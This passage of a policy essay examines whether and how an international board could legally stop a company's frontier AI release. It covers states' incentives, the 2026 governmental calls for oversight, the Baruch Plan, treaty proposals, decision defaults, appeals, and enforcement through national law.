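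But a trustee can be wrong, and nobody can quickly correct the mistake. The parent might need the money for the child's surgery and still be refused. A state that appoints a trustee therefore has to weigh what it gains from the trustee's control over other states against the damage from wrong decisions about its own companies.

### A numerical example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not estimate real risks. Suppose a state considers only two effects of joining. The Board may prevent a harmful release by a foreign rival, and it may wrongly stop a release by one of the state's own companies. The state joins if

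q × H > e × C

Here q is the chance that the Board prevents a rival's harmful release, and H is the harm the release would have done to the state. e is the chance that the Board wrongly stops the state's own company, and C is the resulting loss.

A state with H = 100, q = 0.10, e = 0.20 and C = 30 joins, because the protection is worth 0.10 × 100 = 10 and the expected loss from a mistake is 0.20 × 30 = 6. A leader, a state whose own companies build most of the best models, can already stop those companies under its own law, so it needs the Board to prevent fewer dangerous releases. If its q is 0.03 and the other numbers stay the same, the protection is worth 3 and the leader refuses. With these values of H, e and C, any state needs a q above 0.06 to join.

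| State | q | H | e | C | Value of protection | Expected cost of mistakes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with one of several similar developers | 0.10 | 100 | 0.20 | 30 | 10 | 6 | Join |
| Leader | 0.03 | 100 | 0.20 | 30 | 3 | 6 | Refuse |
| State with no frontier developer | 0.10 | 100 | 0.20 | 2 | 10 | 0.4 | Join |
| State with a developer that expects rivals to hide half their dangerous models | 0.05 | 100 | 0.20 | 30 | 5 | 6 | Refuse |
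| Leader under a more accurate Board | 0.03 | 100 | 0.08 | 30 | 3 | 2.4 | Join |

Distrust of inspections can change whether a state accepts the authority, even if it agrees with other states about the danger. A leader might accept a Board that made fewer mistakes. The drafters could try to reduce mistakes by limiting the Board to a few severe risks or by requiring strong evidence before it stops a release.

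The value of q also depends on who else joins. Suppose each of two leaders has a q of 0.03 if the other stays out and 0.08 if the other joins. Each would join alongside the other, since 8 is more than 6, but neither would join alone. Both could want the treaty and still fail to get it, because each is waiting for the other to join.

The formula leaves out a good deal, including the benefit to the government when the Board correctly stops Kestrel from releasing an AI model that would have harmed Kestrel's own country. A government that trusts its national regulator would probably consider this benefit small.

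The formula also treats a state as one person. A blocked release hurts a few companies that know what they have lost and can lobby ministers. The people who gain may never learn that the Board prevented an attack on their hospital. A government might therefore refuse a treaty that would benefit the country as a whole. Someone who shares Rabkin's view of constitutional government would also object to the formula, because on that view losing self-government is a harm even when all the Board's decisions are right.

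A leader may also gain from restraint in a way that the model omits. Patell and Guest argue that rivals might consider a preventive war if they feared that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power through AI. Restraint would then protect the United States. They claim only that it deserves comparison with other ways of preventing such a war. A binding Board could be one form of restraint, but only if rivals believed that the leader would keep obeying it.

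### What governments asked for in 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway joined others in calling for control of frontier models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), as published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc reports one more country, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

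Besides mandatory testing, the signatories want companies to give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members only to "explore creating" the new international institution.

If such an institution existed, its standard might specify which tests Kestrel should run. Its verifiers could confirm that Kestrel had run them and found the flaw. If the flaw crossed a threshold, the member states would meet. But Kestrel's government would still decide whether to forbid the release on 1 June.

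The list of signatories partly fits the numerical example. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the United States and China as the only two major AI powers, and neither signed. Most of the signatories have much less to lose from a wrongly blocked release. But the example also suggests that they would ask for an override, and they did not. One possible reason is that an override would protect them very little if the United States and China stayed outside the treaty. They may also have chosen weaker terms in the hope that more countries would sign. More than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

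In the Paris call of 9 November, governments added some promises of their own to the companies' commitments. They plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). They also promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including across borders. If Kestrel's model helped someone attack a hospital abroad, clearer rules might help the hospital claim compensation. That could make Kestrel more careful, but it would not give anyone the power to stop the model's release.

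The governments, together with developers and researchers, committed to a common framework for evaluating models. It would cover cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control over AI systems. They intend to use an existing international network for AI measurement and evaluation and to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. They will also study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. In Majone's terms, these evaluators could remain agents, since governments would still decide what to do about the results.

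Several governments attended the Paris meeting without joining the first group of signatories. ABC Color lists the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone among the participants, along with the US Treasury secretary. The first six states to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, according to a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026). Two weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron put the number at 18 heads of state and government, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

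The French presidency's announcement included neither a timetable nor penalties, as Libnanews (2026) observed. Libnanews also reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges about risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute and planned to put AI near the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Both governments seem willing to compare test results, but that is a much smaller commitment than obeying someone else's conclusions about them.

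In July, when the UN's Global Dialogue first met, Guterres asked for more than a comparison of test results, calling for common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Geo News' *UN chief says world must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future* (2026) reports that he compared AI to medicines, which have to be safe before they reach a child. This comparison goes further than most of the proposals, because a national medicines regulator can refuse to approve a drug. But Guterres used it to support a child safety pledge by companies, not to ask for an international body that could refuse to approve models.

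The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted the global AI safety framework to include independent and credible oversight by the Barbados summit in November. He suggested that the first step could be common safety standards, a system for assessing risks, and minimum requirements for independent oversight, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. "Oversight" could mean anything from inspecting an AI model to forbidding its release. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) notes that Guterres also avoided proposing a single approach for every country. His term ends in December 2026, so a successor will have to continue the negotiations.

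In September 2025 China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the UN Security Council that China wants the UN to play "a central role in AI governance" and opposes unilateralism and protectionism (NBC News, *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that even the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping, contrasted with President Trump's wish to leave AI as it is.

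Ma's statement doesn't commit China to letting an outside body stop a Chinese model. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said at the same time that regulation would stay with sovereign jurisdictions and that the UN would offer platforms for cooperation. China can support a central UN role of this kind with little burden on its own companies. As the other major AI power, it would have more to lose from a Board that could give orders, so its support for the UN is weak evidence that it would accept such a Board.

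### The American case against a global regulator

The clearest refusal comes from the United States. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council on 23 September that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", MeriTalk reported. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. Kratsios supports international discussion of AI but does not want it to "drift towards global governance", according to News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026).

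He said that Americans' elected representatives would legislate and regulate for Americans, and that other countries should do the same for their own people. A country that fears job losses could then regulate more strictly than one that badly needs better medical care. Each country's voters could also change the policy if it went wrong, whereas a new government in Kestrel's country would inherit the Board's orders.

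Kratsios also expects a global regulator to slow useful technology. In New Delhi in February, he argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under bureaucratic oversight and centralised control, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. He defines AI sovereignty as a country owning and using the best technology for its people's benefit. He advised countries not to wait until they had tried to build everything themselves. On this view, the Board would reduce a poor country's sovereignty if it kept a useful model out of that country's schools and clinics.

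The Board's members may demand more safety than the public would want, because everyone will know whom to blame if they approve a model that later causes a disaster. But if they delay a model that would have helped doctors find cancers earlier, the patients who die usually cannot know that it would have saved them.

The danger is greater when a single regulator decides for everyone. If one country wrongly blocks the cancer model, doctors elsewhere can still use it, and their results will show the mistake. If a global body blocks it, nobody gets those results. In the numerical example, these lost benefits belong in C. Raising C from 30 to 60 would bring the expected loss from mistakes to 12, and even the ordinary state with a q of 0.10 would then refuse. So if the American argument is right, countries without a lead in AI may also have reason to stay out.

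Kratsios accepts some role for government. MeriTalk reports that he cited government testing of new models with frontier companies, clearinghouses to coordinate fixes to software flaws, and existing powers to prosecute harmful uses. A US official could therefore argue that the government already deals with the main dangers and that the Board would mostly add delay.

The United States is also open to narrower cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that in June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in working with foreign partners on some issues and said that talks with allies about certain security threats were continuing. The Treasury secretary's presence in Paris fits this position. The administration may share warnings about a dangerous model, but it intends to decide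 for itself what American companies must do.

### The middle powers' reply

Middle powers, such as Canada, Japan and Brazil, have considerable economic weight but do not lead in frontier AI. Their main problem with country-by-country regulation is that a national law cannot stop harm that begins in another country. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* raised this point about an earlier speech by Kratsios. Even an American regulator that supervised every American company perfectly could not stop someone abroad from using AI to make a biological weapon that causes a pandemic, or from releasing a cyberthreat that copies itself and adapts.

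This reply also weakens the argument about learning from other countries' results. Other countries can learn from the mistake when one wrongly allows a cancer model that does not work, because the harm falls mostly on its own patients. But if a country wrongly allows a model that helps attackers shut down hospitals everywhere, the country with the weakest rules has in effect chosen the level of risk for all of them. The case for a global regulator is therefore much stronger for severe harms that cross borders than for AI in general. It also depends on how likely those harms are, which governments disagree about.

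National decisions already affect people who have no vote on them. The US order in June against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took both models away from users around the world. According to KSAT, Macron thought it was good that American officials recognised the danger of such models, but he called their response "strictly nationalist". He asked the world's wealthy democracies to regulate together. Guterres complained more generally that most countries have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures.

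Guterres also questions whether governments keep their power by refusing international oversight. At the Barbados summit he said that power was moving from states to a few companies and people. If he is right, a small country that avoids the Board may gain little control over its own future, because a foreign company will make many of the decisions. This argument is weaker for the United States, which has shown that it can give orders to its own companies.

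Middle powers can't make the United States join a treaty, but they can set conditions for selling AI in their own countries. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, whose commentary PYMNTS summarises, propose that they do this together. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa, along with EU members, would admit a company's models only if the company accepted pre-release testing and independent audits. The group could also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents, and try to agree before a summit in Geneva in June 2027 on limits that no developer may cross. Macron similarly argued at the Barbados summit that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris call before entering a market.

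The proposal fits surprisingly well with Kratsios's own principle. Each legislature would regulate what companies may sell to its own people, and no international body would give orders to an American company. Kestrel could refuse the tests and give up its customers in the countries that require them. In the numerical example, the leader refused because the expected harm from the Board's mistakes exceeded the value of its protection by 3. The leader would have reason to accept oversight if doing so also opened markets worth more than 3 to it.

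The main weakness is that middle powers need the leading models. At the G7 summit in June, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models, as Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported. They wanted the models to improve their defences against cyberattacks. A government that fears such attacks may be unwilling to refuse a model that could help it find its own security flaws. If the United States or a developer threatened to withhold access, some members of the group might drop their conditions. Macron said American companies also have something to lose, because nobody would buy AI that might be switched off at any moment.

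The group would also face the commitment problem. Each member might promise to admit only models that pass the tests, then accept a weak test to get a new model a few months before its neighbours. A shared evaluator could make these promises more believable, especially if no single government could replace its staff. The members would then trust an outside body to judge which models may enter their markets, but not whether Kestrel may release its model elsewhere.

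Even a united group could not stop every dangerous release. If Kestrel sold its model only in countries that don't impose the conditions, an attacker there could still use it against a hospital inside the group. The conditions also would not stop Kestrel from training the model or using it internally. They would work best against a company that needs the group's customers and can't easily sell a less safe version of its model elsewhere.

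Some middle powers are also trying to become less dependent. KSAT reports that Macron promised more money for France's AI industry in case international cooperation breaks down. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, told the G7 meeting that democracies should aim to produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable. Middle powers that succeed will be better able to insist on conditions, but they will also have more reason to refuse a Board, because it could wrongly stop their own companies.

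## What an international AI body could order, and by what procedure

The United States now rejects a global regulator for AI, but in 1946 it proposed one for atomic energy. President Truman's negotiator, Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. Parts of the plan have reappeared in proposals for AI.

### The Baruch Plan

Baruch's Atomic Development Authority would have owned or managed every activity that could lead to a bomb, including uranium mining and the production of bomb fuel. Countries could have done less dangerous work, such as making isotopes for hospitals, only if they had a licence and admitted the Authority's inspectors. The Authority would also have done its own research, so that its staff knew at least as much as the scientists they inspected.

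An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had made the case for ownership in a report earlier that year. The committee's advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspection alone would work. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make fuel for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge how a government intended to use it. If the Authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to judge the government's intentions.

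Baruch added penalties. A country would commit an offence if, for example, it kept a bomb, seized one of the Authority's plants or ran a dangerous project without a licence. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can normally veto action against itself or its friends. Baruch told the Commission that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," and he wanted to remove the veto for these offences only.

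The Soviet government refused to give up the veto because it expected the United States and its allies to outvote it. It also objected that an Authority that owned mines and factories could interfere in the whole Soviet economy. Another problem was that the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have to open its territory while the Americans still had a monopoly. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and work out the controls separately.

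In December 1946 the Commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Better terms might not have saved the plan, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build that bomb.

In the earlier numerical example, the leader refused to join because it needed the Board least. In 1946 the United States, which was ahead, proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused because the plan would have preserved the American advantage for years. For the same reason, countries that are behind in AI could reject a treaty that froze development at today's level.

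### Which AI proposals contain an override

Some AI proposals follow Baruch in giving the most dangerous work to an international body. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found several that would create a joint laboratory. Under one, only that laboratory could train models using more than 10²³ floating-point operations, the basic calculations researchers count to measure the size of a training run. Another sets the limit at 10²⁴. But most proposals leave development with companies and differ on what happens when a company and an international body disagree.

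*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would set safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly check compliance. States might refuse to import AI from countries the organisation had not certified. If Kestrel's government ignored the standards, other countries could close their markets to Kestrel, but the organisation could not forbid the release.

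Belfield (2024) proposes adding inspections and a penalty in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would set standards, monitor whether countries met them and eventually inspect data centres. A second agreement would bar members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that did not meet the standards. National regulators would still decide on each release. Kestrel's government could therefore allow the model's release on 1 June, but Kestrel might then struggle to buy chips for the next one.

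Scholefield and colleagues go further, proposing a treaty that would cover models above a certain training size, including military ones. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would audit each model during development. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development paused. The institutes could therefore override a company's decision, although they would do so through its government.

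The institutes are national bodies, however, and the proposal has no rule for settling disagreements among them. Some tests also require security clearance, so only an institute in the developer's own country may be able to run them. Kestrel's home institute could then do the decisive testing on Kestrel's model, and the others would have to trust its result.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes another override. The institute, an American group, thinks superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 needed,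 and require permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A technical body could order a pause in any monitored run that showed worrying capabilities or behaviour.

But the United States and China, the first members of the treaty's governing council, could each veto that order. If the technical body paused an American company's run, the US government could let it resume. A company from a country outside the council would have no government with that power. Inspectors from both countries must also give written permission for each monitored training run, so a Chinese inspector could block an American company's run by not signing. The draft therefore lets a rival government, rather than an independent body, overrule a company.

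Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no AI agreement can work without the two leading powers, and that rules are easier to change when fewer members have a say. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Baruch tried to remove the veto and lost the Soviet Union's support. This draft keeps a veto to encourage both powers to join, but either power can then block the override.

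Some of the strongest proposed powers are for national regulators. Under *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, a company would need a licence to train a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a safety board could order models shut down. The regulator could also withdraw licences, delete systems and pursue offenders under criminal law. ControlAI wants these regulators to be independent, but each would be subject to its own country's law.

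Governments' 2026 proposals are weaker. The September call for control of frontier models does not include a power to give orders, and Singapore's proposed UN convention leaves open whether there would be one.

| Proposal | Who decides | What they can order | Who must obey | Is the order binding? | International override? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | A standards organisation | Nothing; it sets standards and may monitor them | Nobody directly | Only if states adopt the standards | No |
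| Belfield | An agency on standards, national regulators on releases | The agency cannot stop a model, but members withhold chips from countries that fail | States that want chips | Partly | No |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A network of national safety institutes | A pause in development | Member states, which must stop the company | Yes | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues | A technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | A pause in training | Member states and developers within them | Yes, unless vetoed | Yes, with a veto |
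| ControlAI | A national regulator | Refusal of a licence, or a shutdown | Companies | Yes, under national law | No |
| September 2026 call | Not yet settled | Nothing; it envisages standards, verification and meetings | Nobody | No | No |

Of the six, only the two 2025 treaties contain an international override, and neither gives an independent body the final decision. The invented Board goes further than all six because it can stop Kestrel on its own authority.

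### From the trigger to the ruling

The treaty must first specify which models the Board reviews. Most proposals use the size of the training run, because officials can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do. The thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Size can only select models for review, because it doesn't reliably indicate whether a model is dangerous.

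A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today with about 4 × 10²² FLOP in three years, or 27 times less. Some researchers want to revise thresholds every couple of months, which is probably too fast for the parliamentary approval that the German judges' approach requires.

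Suppose Kestrel's model is above the threshold and the treaty gives the Board 60 days to rule. Kestrel submits its evidence on 20 March, so the Board must decide by 19 May. The evidence includes Kestrel's own test results, with the prompts that got the model to help with attacks on hospital networks. Kestrel also has to give the Board's testers more access than ordinary users have, because testers who could only type prompts might miss flaws that they would find by examining the model's inner workings or training it further. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer that refuses access to its training data can lose permission to train.

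Even good access leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose the testers make 300 attempts to get around Kestrel's fix and all fail. If these were a random sample of what attackers will try, the testers could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of attacks would succeed. (The rule of thumb is 3 divided by the number of attempts.) Attackers who tried 50,000 times might still succeed 500 times. The real risk could be higher, because attackers share methods that work.

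The Board therefore needs a standard of proof, a rule for how sure it must be before it acts. Let p be its estimate of the chance that the model would cause serious harm, H the cost of that harm, and D the cost of holding back a safe model. If it wants to keep the expected loss as low as possible, it should stop the release when

p × H > (1 − p) × D

With H = 100 and D = 30, the Board should stop any model with a p above 30 ÷ 130, or about 23%. A civil court's "more likely than not" standard would require a p above 50%, so it would allow a model with a 40% chance of causing the harm. If H were 1,000, the Board's threshold would fall to about 3%. Nobody can estimate p this precisely for a new model, and supporters of strict control could justify almost any ban by choosing a large enough H. The drafters could limit this by listing the harms that count.

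Someone also has to carry the burden of proof, and Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement among researchers about who that should be. Luca Righetti assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous. He argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions is much easier than making a weapon. He therefore wants tests that would convince a sceptic, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

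Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers show that their models are safe, as companies must in other high-risk industries. Ideally, they say, a developer would prove that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, but they accept that this is not yet possible. A Board that insisted on such proof would have to block every frontier model. The Board could more realistically ask Kestrel for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. US nuclear regulators, for example, aim for a reactor core to suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. But Kestrel has only a few weeks of data on its fix, far less than the decades of data that nuclear regulators have on pumps and valves.

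### If the Board does not decide in time

On 19 May one of the nine members is ill and the others split four to four, so whether Kestrel can release its model depends on the treaty's default. If the treaty requires approval before release, Kestrel has to wait. If it allows release unless the members vote to stop it, Kestrel can go ahead on 1 June.

| Situation on 19 May | No release without approval | Release unless stopped |
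|---|---|---|
| The Board approves | Kestrel can release | Kestrel can release |
| The Board forbids | Kestrel must wait | Kestrel must wait |
| The Board splits evenly | Kestrel must wait | Kestrel can release |
| Kestrel has withheld evidence and the Board cannot reach a view | Kestrel must wait | Kestrel can release |
| Governments have left the Board without money or members | No company can release | Every company can release |

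The default also changes how people behave before the deadline. If Kestrel needs approval, it has a reason to hand over its evidence early and answer questions quickly, whereas it can gain by being slow if the release goes ahead unless the Board objects. But requiring approval also lets cautious Board members block a useful model by doing nothing, without ever defending a decision in public. They would have to give reasons for stopping the release if it could otherwise go ahead.

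A government that dislikes the Board can exploit either rule by refusing to fund the Board or fill its empty seats. If companies may release a model unless the Board objects, this can free the government's own companies from oversight. If every release needs the Board's approval, it would halt frontier releases everywhere, including those by the government's own companies. A leading AI state would therefore be less tempted to obstruct the Board under an approval rule, though it might leave the treaty instead.

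The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend does not make clear whether a developer needs the safety institutes' approval or can continue until they object. The institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which suggests that approval is needed. But states have to pause development if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that work can continue until then. The difference would matter for Kestrel's model, because the testers are not convinced that it is safe but have not shown that it is dangerous. Drafters would have to settle this before any government could know what it was agreeing to.

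One regulator can use both defaults. In the United States, a company can generally start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts the trial on hold, but it needs the FDA's approval to sell the drug. A trial involves relatively few patients and doctors can stop it, while a drug on sale may reach millions of people. Scher and colleagues also propose defaults that vary with the risk. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but sales to outsiders would normally be refused. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

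An AI treaty could make similar distinctions. A minor update to a model that runs only on Kestrel's own computers could go ahead after 30 days of silence, since Kestrel could withdraw it later. Kestrel would need approval to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because it could never get them back. Kestrel could withdraw the new model, but not before attackers had used it, so requiring approval seems the better default when the suspected harm is an attack on hospitals.

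### Emergency orders and appeals

Suppose the Board allows the release, and on 10 June hospitals in two countries report attacks that used Kestrel's model. A second 60-day review would be too slow. The treaty could let the Board's chair order Kestrel to switch off the model at once. The order would lapse after a short time unless the full Board confirmed it. Scher and colleagues propose a similar rule for changes to their thresholds. The head of the technical body can tighten a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but after 30 days the change needs the governing council's approval.

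A time limit on the order prevents one official from imposing a permanent ban. But the limit is only safe if the Board can finish its work before the order lapses, and a chair who could renew the order repeatedly could still make the ban permanent. The drafters could allow one renewal and require new evidence for it.

International bodies can act this fast. On the evening of 2 March 1999, Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, the following day. The judges issued an order within a day, but Arizona executed him anyway. In 2001 the Court ruled that such interim orders are binding. A court can order a state to keep someone alive before it decides the case, much as the Board could suspend a model before finding out exactly how the attackers had used it.

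Kestrel also needs a way to appeal, and the treaty has to settle whether the ban applies during the appeal. If an appeal suspended the ban, Kestrel could appeal on 31 May and release the model the next day, making the appeal almost pointless. If the ban stayed in force and the appeal took a year, the model might no longer be worth selling by the time Kestrel won. EU law keeps a decision in force while a company challenges it, but lets judges suspend it in urgent cases. An AI treaty could do the same and give an appeal panel 30 days to rule.

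The panel should probably not repeat all the tests, since it would need a second technical staff and would have little reason to trust that staff over the first. It could ask whether the Board had stayed within its powers, considered Kestrel's evidence and given reasons that followed from it. If Kestrel produced a better fix in July, the fix would need a new review by the Board instead of an appeal.

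### How the IAEA deals with a violation

The IAEA separates finding facts from deciding what to do about them. Its inspectors check nuclear material and report to the Director General, who passes any sign of a violation to the Board of Governors. The board, which represents 35 countries, can find a state in non-compliance by majority vote. The board tells the state to correct the problem and reports the non-compliance to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The agency can withdraw its own assistance, but it cannot close a country's plant.

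In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had not declared. Inspectors investigated for three years. The Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred the case to the Security Council the following February. The Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, fifteen months after the finding and more than four years after the revelation. The Board made a similar finding about Syria in June 2011, and the Council took no action.

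If an AI agency followed this procedure, its inspectors might report Kestrel's flaw in April and the member governments might vote in May. Kestrel could still release the model, because only the Security Council could impose penalties, and any permanent member could veto them. At the pace of the Iranian case, the Council would impose penalties in August of the following year.

However, one advantage of this procedure is that inspectors who don't choose the punishment have less reason to slant their findings, and governments that distrust each other can still accept the same facts. Belfield considers the IAEA successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations, and notes that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. But its inspection powers grew slowly. The first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the model agreement for today's inspections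 came more than a decade after the agency opened in 1957.

### An inspection that goes ahead unless states stop it

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, has a much faster procedure. Any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site in that country. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all members of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 states, vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

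The accused country must let the inspectors onto the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, though it may cover sensitive equipment or limit which rooms they enter. The inspectors then have up to 84 hours to inspect the site. In an AI treaty, a similar rule would help if a member suspected that Kestrel was secretly training a model in an undeclared data centre. Kestrel's government could not block the visit itself, and its allies would need 31 votes overnight to stop it.

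Yet in the convention's first 28 years no state requested a challenge inspection, even though members openly accused one another of violations. A government that requests one may have to reveal how it got its information, and the accused state may respond with its own request. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the evidence is gone, the accused state can claim to have been cleared. The threat of an inspection may deter some cheating, but because no state made a request in those years, there is little evidence either way.

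An AI treaty could avoid some of this reluctance by letting inspectors start investigations themselves, so that no government had to make the accusation. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead requires the governing council to approve challenge inspections. If the council's general consensus rule applies, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites with a single vote, the reverse of the chemical weapons rule.

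### Where the comparison with weapons treaties fails

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its container, but a model is a set of numbers that a thief can copy without removing the original. If Kestrel runs its model only on its own computers, it can obey an order to switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Once anyone can download the weights, such an order achieves very little. Scher and colleagues accept this limit for models that companies have already published. Their draft would restrict large-scale retraining of those models but not try to stop people from using them.

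Belfield argues that training an AI model is a physical process, although the finished model is software. A frontier training run needs a huge data centre, and many steps in making the chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. Nuclear inspection is therefore a fairly good template for controlling training, but a poor one for controlling what happens to the finished model. It also becomes a weaker template for training as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips.

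Tests of AI are also harder to interpret than a laboratory test for a nerve agent. Small changes in a test's wording can change a model's score, and nobody can list every dangerous thing the model might do. The UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Nuclear inspectors face uncertainty too, especially about a government's intentions, but they know which materials can fuel a bomb. The Board would have to make binding decisions on weaker evidence, so it would probably make more mistakes than nuclear inspectors do.

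Models also change faster than most treaty bodies make decisions. Belfield expected monitoring to be manageable because major new generations would come every one to two years. By 2026, leading developers were releasing new models every few months. Ho and colleagues warned that setting international standards is usually slow, and suggested that a small group of frontier AI states might handle urgent risks first. That would save time in negotiations but leave out most of the countries an attack could harm.

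The chemical weapons procedure suggests a better way to speed up decisions, because members agreed in advance on time limits and on what happens if they cannot agree. The Board could do the same for a model release, but it would still have to judge the model itself within 60 days, whereas the Executive Council only has to decide whether to block an inspection.

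## How an international order would reach a private company

Suppose the Board decides in time and, on 19 May, forbids the release. The treaty binds the thirty states that joined it, but Kestrel is a company and not a party to it. Its lawyers can reasonably ask which law it would break by going ahead on 1 June. Baruch's Authority would mostly have avoided this question, because it would have owned or managed the dangerous plants itself. Frontier models, however, belong mostly to companies, and treaties usually leave each government to control the companies in its territory.

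Kestrel could promise in advance to obey the Board, but a company that dislikes the idea won't. An order can reach an unwilling company in four ways. A government can enforce it through national law, or national courts can treat the order itself as legally binding. Other countries can shut the company out of their markets, or several states can share control of the chips it needs.

### Orders that need a national law

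In 1993 police in Houston arrested José Medellín, an 18-year-old Mexican citizen, for the murder of two girls. Nobody told him he could ask the Mexican consulate for help, a right that a treaty gives foreigners under arrest. A Texas court sentenced him to death. Mexico took the United States to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2004 that American courts had to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín. President George W. Bush told the state courts to comply.

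Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the US Supreme Court sided with Texas 6–3. The majority accepted that international law required the United States to follow the ruling, but held that American courts could not apply this duty as domestic law. In the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's decisions, which the majority read as a promise that governments would act later. Congress had passed no law to carry out the promise, and the president could not create such a law by himself. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

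If Kestrel were American and the AI treaty used similar words, Kestrel could release its model on 1 June without breaking any American law. The United States would then be in breach of the treaty, even if the president wanted to obey the Board.

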